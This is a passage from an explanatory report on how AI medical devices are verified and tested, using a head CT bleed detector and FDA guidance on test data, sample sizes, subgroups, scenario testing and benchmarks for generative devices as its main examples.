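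The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some designs are harder to verify than others. One benchmark used vision transformers, a common modern design for image models, cut down to two or three layers. These models read images of 32 by 32 pixels and classify only about 60% correctly. The task was to prove that their answers stay the same under brightness changes of 1/255 of the full range. A head CT scan of 30 slices has almost eight million pixels, while the largest input in the whole competition had 1.2 million values.

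In medical imaging, researchers have so far had to turn to weaker, statistical guarantees. Tumlin and colleagues also worked with networks that outline structures on lung X-rays pixel by pixel, but these were too large for exact verification. They instead used a probabilistic method, which runs the network on a random sample of altered images and infers the range of its outputs. In a demonstration on an object detector, the method needed 9,230 samples for each property to give 99.9% confidence that at most one in a thousand further images drawn in the same way would produce outputs outside the calculated range.

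A reviewer who receives a proof also has to trust the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in both the design and the code of earlier tools meant to guarantee robustness. The verifier competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Many verifiers also analyze the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and Ladner and colleagues note that this can change the result for inputs very close to a decision boundary.

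Suppose the head CT manufacturer overcame these obstacles and proved, for each of 1,000 stored scans, that changing every pixel by up to 16 of the 4,096 brightness levels never alters the result. Reviewers could then rule out failures caused by slight image noise on those scans. The proof would not apply to the next patient's scan, which would differ from all 1,000 by far more than 16 levels. It also would not help with a disease pattern that none of the 1,000 patients had. If the model missed a bleed on one of the stored scans, the proof would show that it also misses the bleed on every slightly noisier copy.

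A larger region would not solve this. A region large enough to include a new bleed contains images on which the answer should change, so "the answer stays the same" is the wrong property to prove. To state the right property, the engineer would need a mathematical definition of which images show bleeding, and that definition would be enough to write the software by hand.

Proofs are much more useful for small models whose inputs have a clear clinical meaning. If a network calculates an insulin dose from five measurements, the proof can cover every permitted combination of their values. An engineer could try to prove properties that reviewers would care about, such as that the dose never exceeds 60 units, or that a lower glucose reading never leads to a higher dose. But a line of ordinary code after the model would enforce the 60-unit limit more simply.

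### Enclosing a model in fixed rules

Suppose a model proposes an insulin dose, and hand-written code keeps it within 20% of the current dose and below a maximum set by the clinician. If the current dose is 20 units and the model proposes 60, the patient gets 24. Engineers can test this code without testing the model, because the limits hold whatever the model proposes. The code's only inputs are the proposed dose, the current dose and the maximum, so tests at and around each limit, or a short proof, can establish that it works.

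The software needs the fixed maximum as well as the limit on each change, because four increases of 20% in a row would more than double the dose. Even with both limits, the dose can be wrong, since a patient who needed a reduction to 16 units could still receive 24.

UpDoc, which makes insulin software for adults with type 2 diabetes, went further and kept the learned part out of the dose calculation. FDA (2025) cleared the product on 23 December 2025 (K253281). A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, the software can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment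 plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists UpDoc's predicate as d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator that patients operate by keypad. UpDoc submitted software documentation, a risk analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians tried out the critical tasks. The summary's entries under "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" are both "Not applicable". This evidence is reasonable for the dose calculation, because the clinician supplies the rules and engineers can check that the software follows them. The future changes that FDA authorised in advance must also keep the dosing deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

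The decision summary lists a "Conversation Service" among the product's components but never mentions a language model. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that FDA had cleared the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, also describes a language model that handles the conversation. Yet in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. Perhaps FDA classes the product as a dose calculator and regards the conversation as a way of entering data.

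The fixed rules offer the least protection when data is being entered. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is 50, which is dangerously low, and the language model records 150. With a target range of 80 to 130, the dose calculator could follow every rule as designed and still raise her insulin from 20 units to 24, when it should have told her to eat something sweet. If she says that she has felt "a bit shaky since lunch" and the model doesn't record this as a symptom, the safety lock won't engage. The model could also garble a correct instruction when passing it on to her.

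UpDoc may have tested for such errors. FDA's summary refers to testing "across anticipated use scenarios" and concludes that users can operate the product safely, but it doesn't report how often the product records something wrong during a conversation. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, published eight months after the clearance, proposes tests that would suit the conversational part of the product. According to Innolitics' summary, these would check whether a device recognises emergencies, stays within its permitted scope and responds consistently when a user rephrases a message or speaks with a different accent. A manufacturer can also reduce the risk by design, for instance by having the patient confirm the recorded number on screen before the software calculates a dose.

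Fixed rules can do less for the head CT software. A jump from 20 units of insulin to 60 is suspicious in any patient, so simple code can block it. "No alert" is the correct output for most head scans, and simple code can't detect when it is wrong. The hospital can still limit the delay from a missed bleed by moving any scan that has waited an hour to the front of the queue, flagged or not. Engineers can test that timer completely. But the number of patients with bleeds who would wait the full hour depends on how many bleeds the model misses, which the manufacturer can only estimate from a sample of patients.

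## Testing on a sample of patients

The manufacturer estimates how many bleeds the software misses by running it on stored scans with known answers and counting the errors. This is a standalone performance study, which tests the software without a clinician.

FDA gives its fullest advice on these studies in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it had not finalised by early December 2026. FDA had the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that it had become one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would only make recommendations, but a manufacturer that ignores the draft should expect questions from FDA reviewers.

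### Test data and the right answers

Suppose the head CT manufacturer collects 2,000 scans from five hospitals. It takes 600 consecutive scans with fresh bleeding and 1,400 randomly selected scans without it.

These scans count as test data only if the manufacturer has kept them out of development. In the draft, FDA defines test data as data for verification and validation, and excludes data used to build the model. Development includes training, tuning (in which developers compare versions and settings) and "tuning evaluation", which many developers call internal testing. Many AI developers call tuning "validation", but FDA asks manufacturers not to, because in device law validation means objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use.

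If developers try 50 versions of a model on the same 500 scans and keep the best, its lead over the others is partly luck, and its accuracy will probably fall on new scans. The draft includes an invented submission for software that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The model detects 87% of cases in the tuning evaluation data and 84% in the test data. Yet FDA's table comparing the product with its predicate uses the 87% figure.

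Developers also need to stay away from the test scans until the model is final. If they look at the missed bleeds, adjust the model and run it again, they have turned the test scans into development data. Reusing one test set for successive versions can cause the same problem more gradually.

FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. A model that had learned to associate one scanner's image texture with bleeding, as in the earlier example, would probably do worse at a hospital with different machines. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, using data from each of three US hospitals. Performance dropped substantially when they tested a model on patients from the other two hospitals.

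FDA says that one test site is generally not enough and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It warns that foreign data may not represent US patients and medical practice, so these devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, said algorithms should be validated in the population they are meant for, MedTech Dive reported.

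The study also needs a reference standard, which supplies the answer that counts as correct for each patient. FDA describes it as the "best available representative truth". In the Disease X example, it is an ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days of the ECG. There is no equally convenient second test for bleeding on a head CT, so the manufacturer asks three radiologists to read every scan independently, without seeing the software's output, and uses the majority view as the reference standard.

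The radiologists will sometimes be wrong. If two of them overlook a faint bleed, the study records the scan as bleed-free. It then counts a false alarm if the software flags the scan, and a success if the software misses the bleed too. The second error is more worrying, because a model trained on radiologists' labels may well miss the same bleeds that radiologists miss. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, how much the clinicians disagreed, and how the study handles unclear cases. A manufacturer that dropped every scan on which its radiologists disagreed would remove many of the hardest scans from the test.

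### Passing or failing

Suppose the software flags 540 of the 600 bleeds. Its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it detects, is 90%. It also leaves 1,260 of the 1,400 other scans unflagged, so its specificity, the share of bleed-free scans it does not flag, is also 90%.

Another 2,000 patients would have given slightly different figures, so the manufacturer reports a 95% confidence interval for each. If it repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is 87.3% to 92.2% for sensitivity and 88.3% to 91.5% for specificity. The specificity interval is narrower because it comes from more scans.

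FDA expects the manufacturer to set its acceptance criteria before the study and to compare them with the lower limit of the interval rather than the measured value. If the criterion for sensitivity is 85%, the software passes because the lower limit, 87.3%, is above it. If the criterion is 88%, the software fails, although it detected 90% of the bleeds in the study. To pass at 88% with the same measured sensitivity, the manufacturer would need a study with roughly 1,000 bleeds. Setting the criterion in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing 85% after seeing the results.

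In the Disease X example, the lower limits must reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. The product passes both, with 82.9% and 54.1%. But positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, and 20% of the study's patients had it. In a population where 5% have Disease X, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 21%. The 50% criterion is therefore meaningful only if the study's patients resemble the people the product will screen.

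A manufacturer can also raise its score by rejecting difficult scans. Suppose the software had rejected 24 of the 60 scans with undetected bleeds because they were blurred. Leaving those out would raise sensitivity to 540 out of 576, or 93.8%. Blur isn't random, since a confused patient with a bleed may be less able to lie still than a healthy one. FDA gives the example of two hypothetical skin disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model, where the one that rejects more photographs appears more accurate. It recommends reporting how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the results as if it had got all of them wrong, which would return the head CT device's sensitivity to 90%.

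### How many scans rule out a rare failure?

A confidence interval a few percentage points wide is good enough for an overall sensitivity of 90%. It is much less useful for the rate of a serious failure that should almost never happen, such as the software attaching one patient's alert to another patient's scan.

If this failure has probability p on each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of seeing none in n scans is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but the smallest samples, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 scans without a failure, the manufacturer can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a device with a true rate of 1% would still show no failures in 300 scans about one time in 20.

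One observed failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the manufacturer needs over half as many scans again.

| Failure rate to rule out | Scans needed if none fails | Scans needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These numbers are larger under the stricter convention that FDA typically uses for a study's main results, a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% at each end. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 37,000 scans without a failure.

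A hospital that takes 10,000 head scans a year would need three years to produce 30,000. If three radiologists spent five minutes each on every scan, labelling them would take 7,500 hours. For failures that can occur only when there is a bleed, the manufacturer needs 30,000 scans with a bleed, which would take that hospital 30 years to collect.

The rule also assumes the scans are independent. Suppose the 300 clean scans came from 100 patients with three scans each. If the software's errors depend mainly on a patient's anatomy, the second and third scans add almost no information, and the bound is closer to 3% than 1%. FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow, and recommends statistical methods that account for them.

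Scans from one hospital can have a similar problem, because they share scanners, settings and staff. Suppose the software fails badly at hospitals with a certain scanner setting and works at the rest. The five hospitals in the study are then a sample of five, however many scans each contributes. If none of the five has the problem, the 95% upper bound on the share of affected hospitals is 45%. With three hospitals, the number that FDA's draft suggests may be appropriate, the bound is 63%. Both figures assume that the manufacturer picked hospitals at random, but it probably used ones that were willing to share their data. For a failure of this kind, 200 scans from each of 50 hospitals would be far better evidence than 10,000 scans from one.

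By the same arithmetic, a condition present in one scan in 1,000 will be absent from a sample of 1,000 scans about 37% of the time. The manufacturer needs about 3,000 scans to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

### Failures hidden in an average

Suppose 30 of the 600 bleeds in the study are in the brainstem, where dense bone nearby often leaves streaks on CT images. If the software missed all 30 and 30 others, its overall sensitivity would still be 90% and it would pass. Patients with brainstem bleeds particularly need an early reading, because these bleeds can kill quickly.

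Separate results for brainstem bleeds would reveal a failure this large, as they would for the thin bleeds in the earlier comparison with a predicate. Smaller problems are harder to rule out. Even if the software detected all 30 brainstem bleeds, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for them would be about 9.5%. For 600 bleeds without a miss, the bound would be 0.5%. The subgroup is a twentieth of the sample, so the lowest bound the study can establish for it is about 20 times higher.

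Overall performance figures have hidden poor performance in subgroups of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without a drain. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model did worst on untreated patients, who had most to gain from detection. The overall figure hid this because the labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, not whether the patient had a drain.

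FDA recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, among other factors. Such an analysis would have revealed the brainstem problem if the manufacturer had recorded where each bleed was. It might not have revealed the problem with chest drains, since a drain is a sign of treatment and not a feature of the patient, the disease or the scanner. A reviewer can ask for results by any recorded factor, but someone has to go back to the images to check a factor that wasn't recorded.

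The draft is fairly lenient about subgroup size. A manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically sound result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so that the results have some meaning. Of the 25,000 patients in the Disease X study, 75 (0.3%) are Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the whole study, the estimate of sensitivity for this group is based on 15 patients. If the device detected 13 of the 15, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%.

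A large subgroup can also fall short of a criterion that the whole study meets. In the same example, 51.4% of positive results were correct at hospital B, which supplied about 5,300 patients. FDA left the subgroup intervals blank, but if a fifth of hospital B's patients had the disease, the interval would run from about 49% to 54%, with a lower limit below the 50% required for the whole study. The example does not require each hospital to meet the criterion separately, so the product passes.

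If a device must pass in every subgroup, it can fail by chance. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 independent subgroups, and in each the device has a 5% chance of looking worse than it really is by enough to raise concern. This will happen in at least one subgroup about 64% of the time, which is one reason to name the important subgroups in advance. When a reviewer finds a poor result in a subgroup that nobody named, it usually makes sense to ask for more patients of that kind, since the result could be bad luck.

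### Choosing patients on purpose

The manufacturer can choose the mix of patients in its study. The study is already enriched, meaning it contains a larger share of the cases of interest than ordinary practice does. Bleeds make up 30% of the study's scans but 10% of a typical hospital's. To get 600 bleeds from consecutive scans, the manufacturer would have had to label about 6,000 scans instead of 2,000.

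Enrichment makes the alerts look more reliable than they will be in use. In the study, the software sent 540 correct alerts and 140 false ones, so 79% were correct. In the earlier example of a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, only half were correct. The manufacturer knows how common bleeds are in practice, so it can recalculate the percentage of correct alerts for that rate.

The search for bleeds creates a harder problem. Staff usually search old radiology reports for words such as "haemorrhage", which finds only the bleeds that a radiologist noticed. A scan with an overlooked bleed is filed as normal. It can enter the study only as one of the 1,400 supposedly bleed-free scans, and it counts as a bleed only if the three study radiologists recognise it. An enriched set may therefore contain too few subtle bleeds, which would make the software's sensitivity look better than it is.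 Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many bleeds radiologists miss.

Stratified sampling takes a planned number of cases from each subgroup. If brainstem bleeds are 5% of all bleeds, a manufacturer would need about 60,000 consecutive head scans to find 300. It could instead search the archives of several hospitals for 300 brainstem bleeds and combine them with 300 other bleeds.

Suppose the software detects 60% of the brainstem bleeds and 92% of the rest. The simple average over this sample is 76%, but that isn't the sensitivity a real hospital would see. The manufacturer has to weight each result by how common that type of bleed is. Brainstem bleeds make up 5% of cases, so overall sensitivity is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 92% = 90.4%. Compared with 600 bleeds sampled without regard to type, the margin of error for brainstem bleeds shrinks from about 17 percentage points to 6. The margin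 for overall sensitivity grows from 2.4 points to 2.9, because fewer of the 600 cases are of the common types. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to learn that the software misses two in five brainstem bleeds.

The weights also have to be right. At a specialist stroke centre where 15% of bleeds are in the brainstem, the same software would have an overall sensitivity of about 87%. Such a hospital would find the two separate figures more useful than the weighted average.

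Stratification requires many more cases when the subgroups overlap. Five types of bleed, two makes of scanner and three age bands make 30 combinations. With 300 bleeds in each, the study would need 9,000, and some combinations might be so uncommon that no archive has 300. So manufacturers have to decide which subgroups matter most, and their list of foreseeable failures is the obvious guide. But filling quotas for the subgroups on that list may leave fewer cases in which to discover a subgroup that the list omits.

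### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample can give some idea of how much it missed. Suppose the software has 20 separate failure modes, each affecting one scan in 1,000. In a random sample of 1,000 scans, each mode has about a 37% chance of not appearing, so about seven of the 20 will be missing. Together, these seven will affect about 0.7% of future scans. The manufacturer doesn't know this, because it has never seen these failures.

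It can, however, count the failure modes that appeared exactly once. Each mode also has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about seven will. Seven divided by 1,000 is 0.7%, which is also the share of future scans that the missing modes will affect.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. If f₁ is the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once in n scans, the chance that the next scan shows a failure mode not yet seen is about f₁/n. The estimate works even when some failure modes are more common than others. Suppose the manufacturer removes each scan in turn and checks whether its failure mode appears in any of the others. The failure mode will be missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once in the sample, which happens for f₁ of the n scans. The next patient's scan should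 show a new failure mode about as often.

To apply this to the head CT study, engineers and radiologists would examine the 60 missed bleeds and sort them by what seems to have gone wrong. Suppose they find a dozen types, five of which contain only one scan each. The estimate is 5/600, or about 0.8%, so a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year could expect the software to miss about eight of them in ways the study never revealed. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few types, and another sample of 600 bleeds could easily have produced two single-scan types or nine.

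The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the failures. If they treat all 60 as one type, "missed bleed", no type appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they treat each failure as its own type, the estimate is 10%. Neither extreme is reasonable, but careful analysts could still disagree about whether a thin bleed on a blurred scan belongs with the thin bleeds, with the blurred scans or on its own. The manufacturer should write down its sorting rules before anyone looks at the failures, and ideally have two teams sort them separately.

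The estimate also requires the sample to resemble future patients. The 600 bleeds were consecutive, so they may represent bleeds at those five hospitals reasonably well, but not bleeds at a hospital with a different scanner setting. A failure caused by that setting would be absent from the study, then appear on scan after scan once such a hospital installed the software. In the stratified sample, the manufacturer chose how many brainstem bleeds to include, so it can't apply the simple formula to the whole set. It would have to calculate an estimate for each type of bleed and then weight those estimates.

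The count omits failures that the reference standard doesn't detect. If the radiologists and the software overlook the same bleed, nobody records a failure. The estimate also measures only how often unseen failures will occur, not how serious they will be. A new kind of failure that delays an urgent scan by two minutes counts the same as one that delays it by two hours.

For these reasons the Good-Turing estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If a study keeps producing failure types that appear only once, reviewers have good grounds for asking for more data before deciding. A low estimate is weaker evidence, because it applies only to patients like those in the study and to failures that somebody could recognise.

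### What manufacturers report

Most public evidence about these studies comes from the summaries that FDA publishes after it authorises a device. Wu and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the only studies were retrospective, using data collected before the study began. Ninety-three summaries did not report an evaluation at more than one site, and 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Only 71 gave a sample size, and the median was 300 cases. If half of those cases had the disease and the device detected 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 84% to 94%.

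A larger and more recent survey shows limited improvement. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices on FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 505 had a clinical performance study, 218 were recorded as having none, and 180 had no information either way. Of the 43 devices recalled by then, 13 had a reported study.

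More than half of the 505 studies had no design on record. Of the 246 with a known design, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. So at least 53 of the 903 devices (6%) had prospective evidence, compared with at most 4 of the 130 that Wu and colleagues reviewed (3%). Lunde's count of prospective trials, given earlier, is lower partly because Lunde found registrations through links in FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial not linked there.

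Information about subgroups is also scarce. Windecker and colleagues found some for sex in 145 of the 505 studies and for age in 117, equal to 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The 17 devices in the older survey were 13% of its total. The two surveys didn't count exactly the same thing, but there is little sign of progress.

Even the basic results are often missing. The public records gave a sensitivity for 183 devices and a specificity for 176, so a hospital could look up the sensitivity of only about one device in five. They gave an AUC for 82. Most of the reported values were above 0.80, but a few devices combined a high AUC with a very low sensitivity or specificity. This can happen because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't depend on the threshold the manufacturer sets for an alert. A bleed detector could rank nearly every scan correctly and still miss most bleeds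 if its threshold were too high.

These surveys cover only public information, which may be much less than what FDA's reviewers saw. A manufacturer can submit results for every scanner and age group without any of them appearing in the summary. Stored scans are a reasonable way to measure how often software detects a bleed, so the 126 retrospective evaluations are not alarming in themselves. The missing site counts and subgroup results are more serious, since a hospital needs them to judge whether the device will work on its own patients.

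FDA's draft would address some of this by recommending that a device's labelling state where the test data came from, how many cases there were, what criteria the manufacturer set in advance and how the device performed in important subgroups, with confidence intervals. European hospitals have even less information. As Windecker and colleagues point out, Europe has no dedicated public list of authorised AI devices, so nobody can run the same survey there.

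## Testing chosen and constructed scenarios

A manufacturer that already suspects a problem with a rare bleed can search hospital archives for examples rather than wait for them to turn up in a random sample. For the type that appears in one head scan in 5,000, it would have to label about 300,000 consecutive scans to get 60 examples. It could instead search three years of archives from ten hospitals that each do 10,000 head scans a year, which should contain about 60.

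Scenario-based assessment tests a device on situations that testers choose or construct because they might expose a failure. Testers may collect unusual cases, alter an image, simulate a patient or invent a conversation. This can show how a device behaves in conditions that didn't occur at the study hospitals, but not how often those conditions arise.

### Where scenarios come from

The obvious scenarios to test come from the risk analysis, where the head CT manufacturer has already listed thin bleeds along the skull, calcium deposits that look like blood, and incomplete scans. It can collect or make examples of each. Many of the incident reports that Mitra and colleagues discuss involved missing or wrong data, so the manufacturer should also test the software on scans with missing slices, slices in the wrong order, or another patient's details.

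People who work with scans can suggest more scenarios. A radiologist knows which bleeds trainees tend to overlook, and a technologist knows that confused patients may turn their heads halfway through a scan.

Engineers can also alter stored scans and compare the software's output before and after. They might blur an image, add noise or remove every third slice. These changes don't affect whether the patient has a bleed, so nobody needs to label the scan again. But simulated blur may not look like blur from a moving head, so the manufacturer should compare some altered scans with scans blurred by real movement before relying on the rest.

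A program can search for failures. Suppose it draws an artificial bleed on a bleed-free scan, then changes the bleed's thickness, brightness and position step by step, keeping each change that lowers the model's score. If alerts stop whenever a bleed along the skull is thinner than 4 mm, the manufacturer has found a possible limit to check on real patients' scans. The search can also produce images that no patient could have, which radiologists need to reject.

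### Four scenarios for the head CT device

The manufacturer writes a pass rule for each scenario before running the test.

| Scenario | Scans | Pass rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 200 scans with bleeds that the software flagged when sharp, each blurred at three strengths | At each of the two milder strengths, flags at least 190; at the strongest, flags every scan or shows a "not analysed" notice |
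| New scanner | 150 scans with bleeds and 150 without, from a model that one of the two named makers launched after training ended | Flags at least 130 of the bleeds and at most 20 of the other scans |
| Post-surgical anatomy | 100 scans with fresh bleeding, from patients who have had brain surgery | Flags at least 90, counting a "not analysed" notice as a flag |
| Rare bleed | 60 bleeds of the type found in one scan in 5,000 | Flags at least 52 |

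At the two milder strengths of blur, a "not analysed" notice counts as a failure, because otherwise the software could pass by returning it for every imperfect scan. At the strongest blur, the notice is acceptable because a radiologist might also struggle to read the scan.

The intended use excludes patients who have had brain surgery, but some of their scans will reach the software anyway. A "not analysed" notice is therefore a correct response to those scans.

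The rule for the rare bleed is fairly lenient. If the software flags 52 of 60 cases, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 75%. The software would have to flag at least 57 to raise that limit above 85%. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the stricter rule or for more cases.

Nobody can list every possible situation, so nobody can say what share of them these four scenarios represent. Reviewers can still compare the scenarios with the risk analysis and the intended-use statement. Every foreseeable failure in the risk analysis and every testable claim in the intended-use statement should have at least one scenario. Counting the pairs of attributes that the scenarios cover can also reveal gaps, as it can in an ordinary test set.

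A manufacturer can also estimate how many types of failure its scenarios have missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams design scenarios separately. One team finds 12 types of failure, the other finds ten, and eight types are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's types, so its ten are probably about two thirds of all the types, which gives a total of 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one remains undiscovered. If only four types were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 still undiscovered.

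The calculation assumes that each team's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Two teams of radiologists from similar hospitals will tend to think of the same situations, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

### Models that score the same but fail differently

A device that scores well on ordinary test data may still need testing on these scenarios. The best-known evidence for this comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The random start that Kim describes can then determine which of these models the developer gets.

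One experiment compared ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting numbers for the final stage of training. Their AUCs were close together on 3,712 ordinary test images. The AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). The match between predicted risk and actual disease was almost the same for two of the versions on the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed between them on the new one.

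D'Amour and colleagues' evidence from skin photographs was weaker. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. Only one group, with 798 images, showed a difference that looked systematic (p = 0.03), and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

The effect was much larger for everyday photographs. Across 50 versions of one image classifier, accuracy on the original photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on the originals was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered images. These models are old, but the same problem appeared in a larger model that first trained on far more images.

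With underspecification, one version of a model may work well with a new scanner while another works badly, and reviewers can't tell which is which from ordinary test scores. This differs from the problem with the model that learned to associate one scanner's image texture with bleeding. That shortcut improves accuracy at the training hospitals, so most versions of the model would probably learn it.

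A scenario result therefore applies to only one trained model. If the head CT manufacturer retrains its model on the same scans, it can't assume that the retrained version will handle the new scanner as the old one did. It could train ten versions and keep the one that does best in the scenarios, but those scenarios would then be development data, and the final test would need new scenarios.

### Simulated patients

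Stored data can't fully test a device that acts on a patient and then responds to the result. When an implanted defibrillator treats a patient, for example, the heartbeats it senses next depend on that treatment. Engineers can instead connect the device's software to a computer model of a heart.

Yang, Gu and Jiang (2021), in *Model-based Pre-clinical Trials for Medical Devices Using Statistical Model Checking*, did this for two defibrillator algorithms. A defibrillator should treat a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but not a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, which is not fatal. Guidant had expected its algorithm, RhythmID, to carry 25% less risk of inappropriate treatment than Medtronic's PRLogic. In Guidant's trial of 1,962 patients, called RIGHT, the risk was 34% higher.

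Yang and colleagues compared the same two algorithms on virtual patients. Their heart model has parts that generate and conduct electrical signals, each with its own timing, and it switches at random between normal and fast rhythms. For each virtual patient, a program draws 68 parameters at random from distributions based on published research. It then runs each algorithm on a copy of the patient and records any inappropriate treatment. The heart model's internal state shows which rhythm is present, so no physician has to judge the recording.

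Statistical model checking determines how many patients to simulate. Patients on whom both algorithms do equally well don't show which is better. If the algorithms were equally good, each would be equally likely to do worse on any remaining patient, and a given algorithm would do worse on at least 20 of 25 such patients only about 0.2% of the time. Checking the results after every patient increases the risk of a wrong conclusion, so the method uses stopping limits that allow for repeated checks. After 582 simulations, the results showed with 95% confidence that RhythmID was more likely to treat inappropriately, which agrees with RIGHT.

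The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method. The simulation tested which algorithm was worse, not by how much, so there were only two possible answers, and the correct one was already known from RIGHT's published results. Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the algorithms from public descriptions, though a manufacturer could run its own code. They drew the 68 parameters independently, but some of them probably vary together in real hearts. The 95% confidence applies to the virtual patients, and running more simulations can't correct an error in the heart model. Yang and colleagues describe such tests as a complement to clinical trials.

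The method works best when the device receives a few signals that engineers know how to model. A learned insulin controller would suit it, because a simulated patient's glucose could respond to each dose. A CT image is much harder to simulate from scratch. As a partial substitute, engineers can draw artificial bleeds on real scans. They know where each artificial bleed is, so they don't have to rely on the reference radiologists to find it. But artificial bleeds include only the features that engineers know to draw.

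### FDA's ten benchmark elements

Constructed scenarios matter even more for generative devices, whose users can type anything. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA proposes to begin evaluating these devices with benchmarking. The law firm WSGR says FDA uses the term for published, reusable tests and datasets that measure performance at a particular time, though a manufacturer could also write tests for its own device.

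Innolitics lists the proposal's ten elements. The manufacturer would use those that suit its device's intended use and risk. The tenth element applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps themselves.

| Group | Element | What a test would look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a patient gets worse; false reassurance; needless alarm |
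| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether tricks, emotional pressure or a long chat draw it into other tasks; refusing too much also fails |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
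| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain and considerate language; wording that pressures users or encourages too much trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
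| Agentic conduct | Acting safely | Noticing errors from other software; asking a person before irreversible steps |

Testing robustness requires repeating each scenario because a generative model can give different answers to the same input. A device that recognises a particular emergency on 90% of attempts will probably pass a single test, but it has about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. The manufacturer has to decide in advance how many attempts to make and how many failures to allow.

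FDA would apply these tests to "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". A foundation model's own scores would not be enough, because the manufacturer adds instructions, reference documents, filters and a user interface, each of which can change the result. For example, a foundation model might reliably tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, but when the manufacturer instructs it to keep every answer under 40 words, it might sometimes list possible causes and omit that advice.

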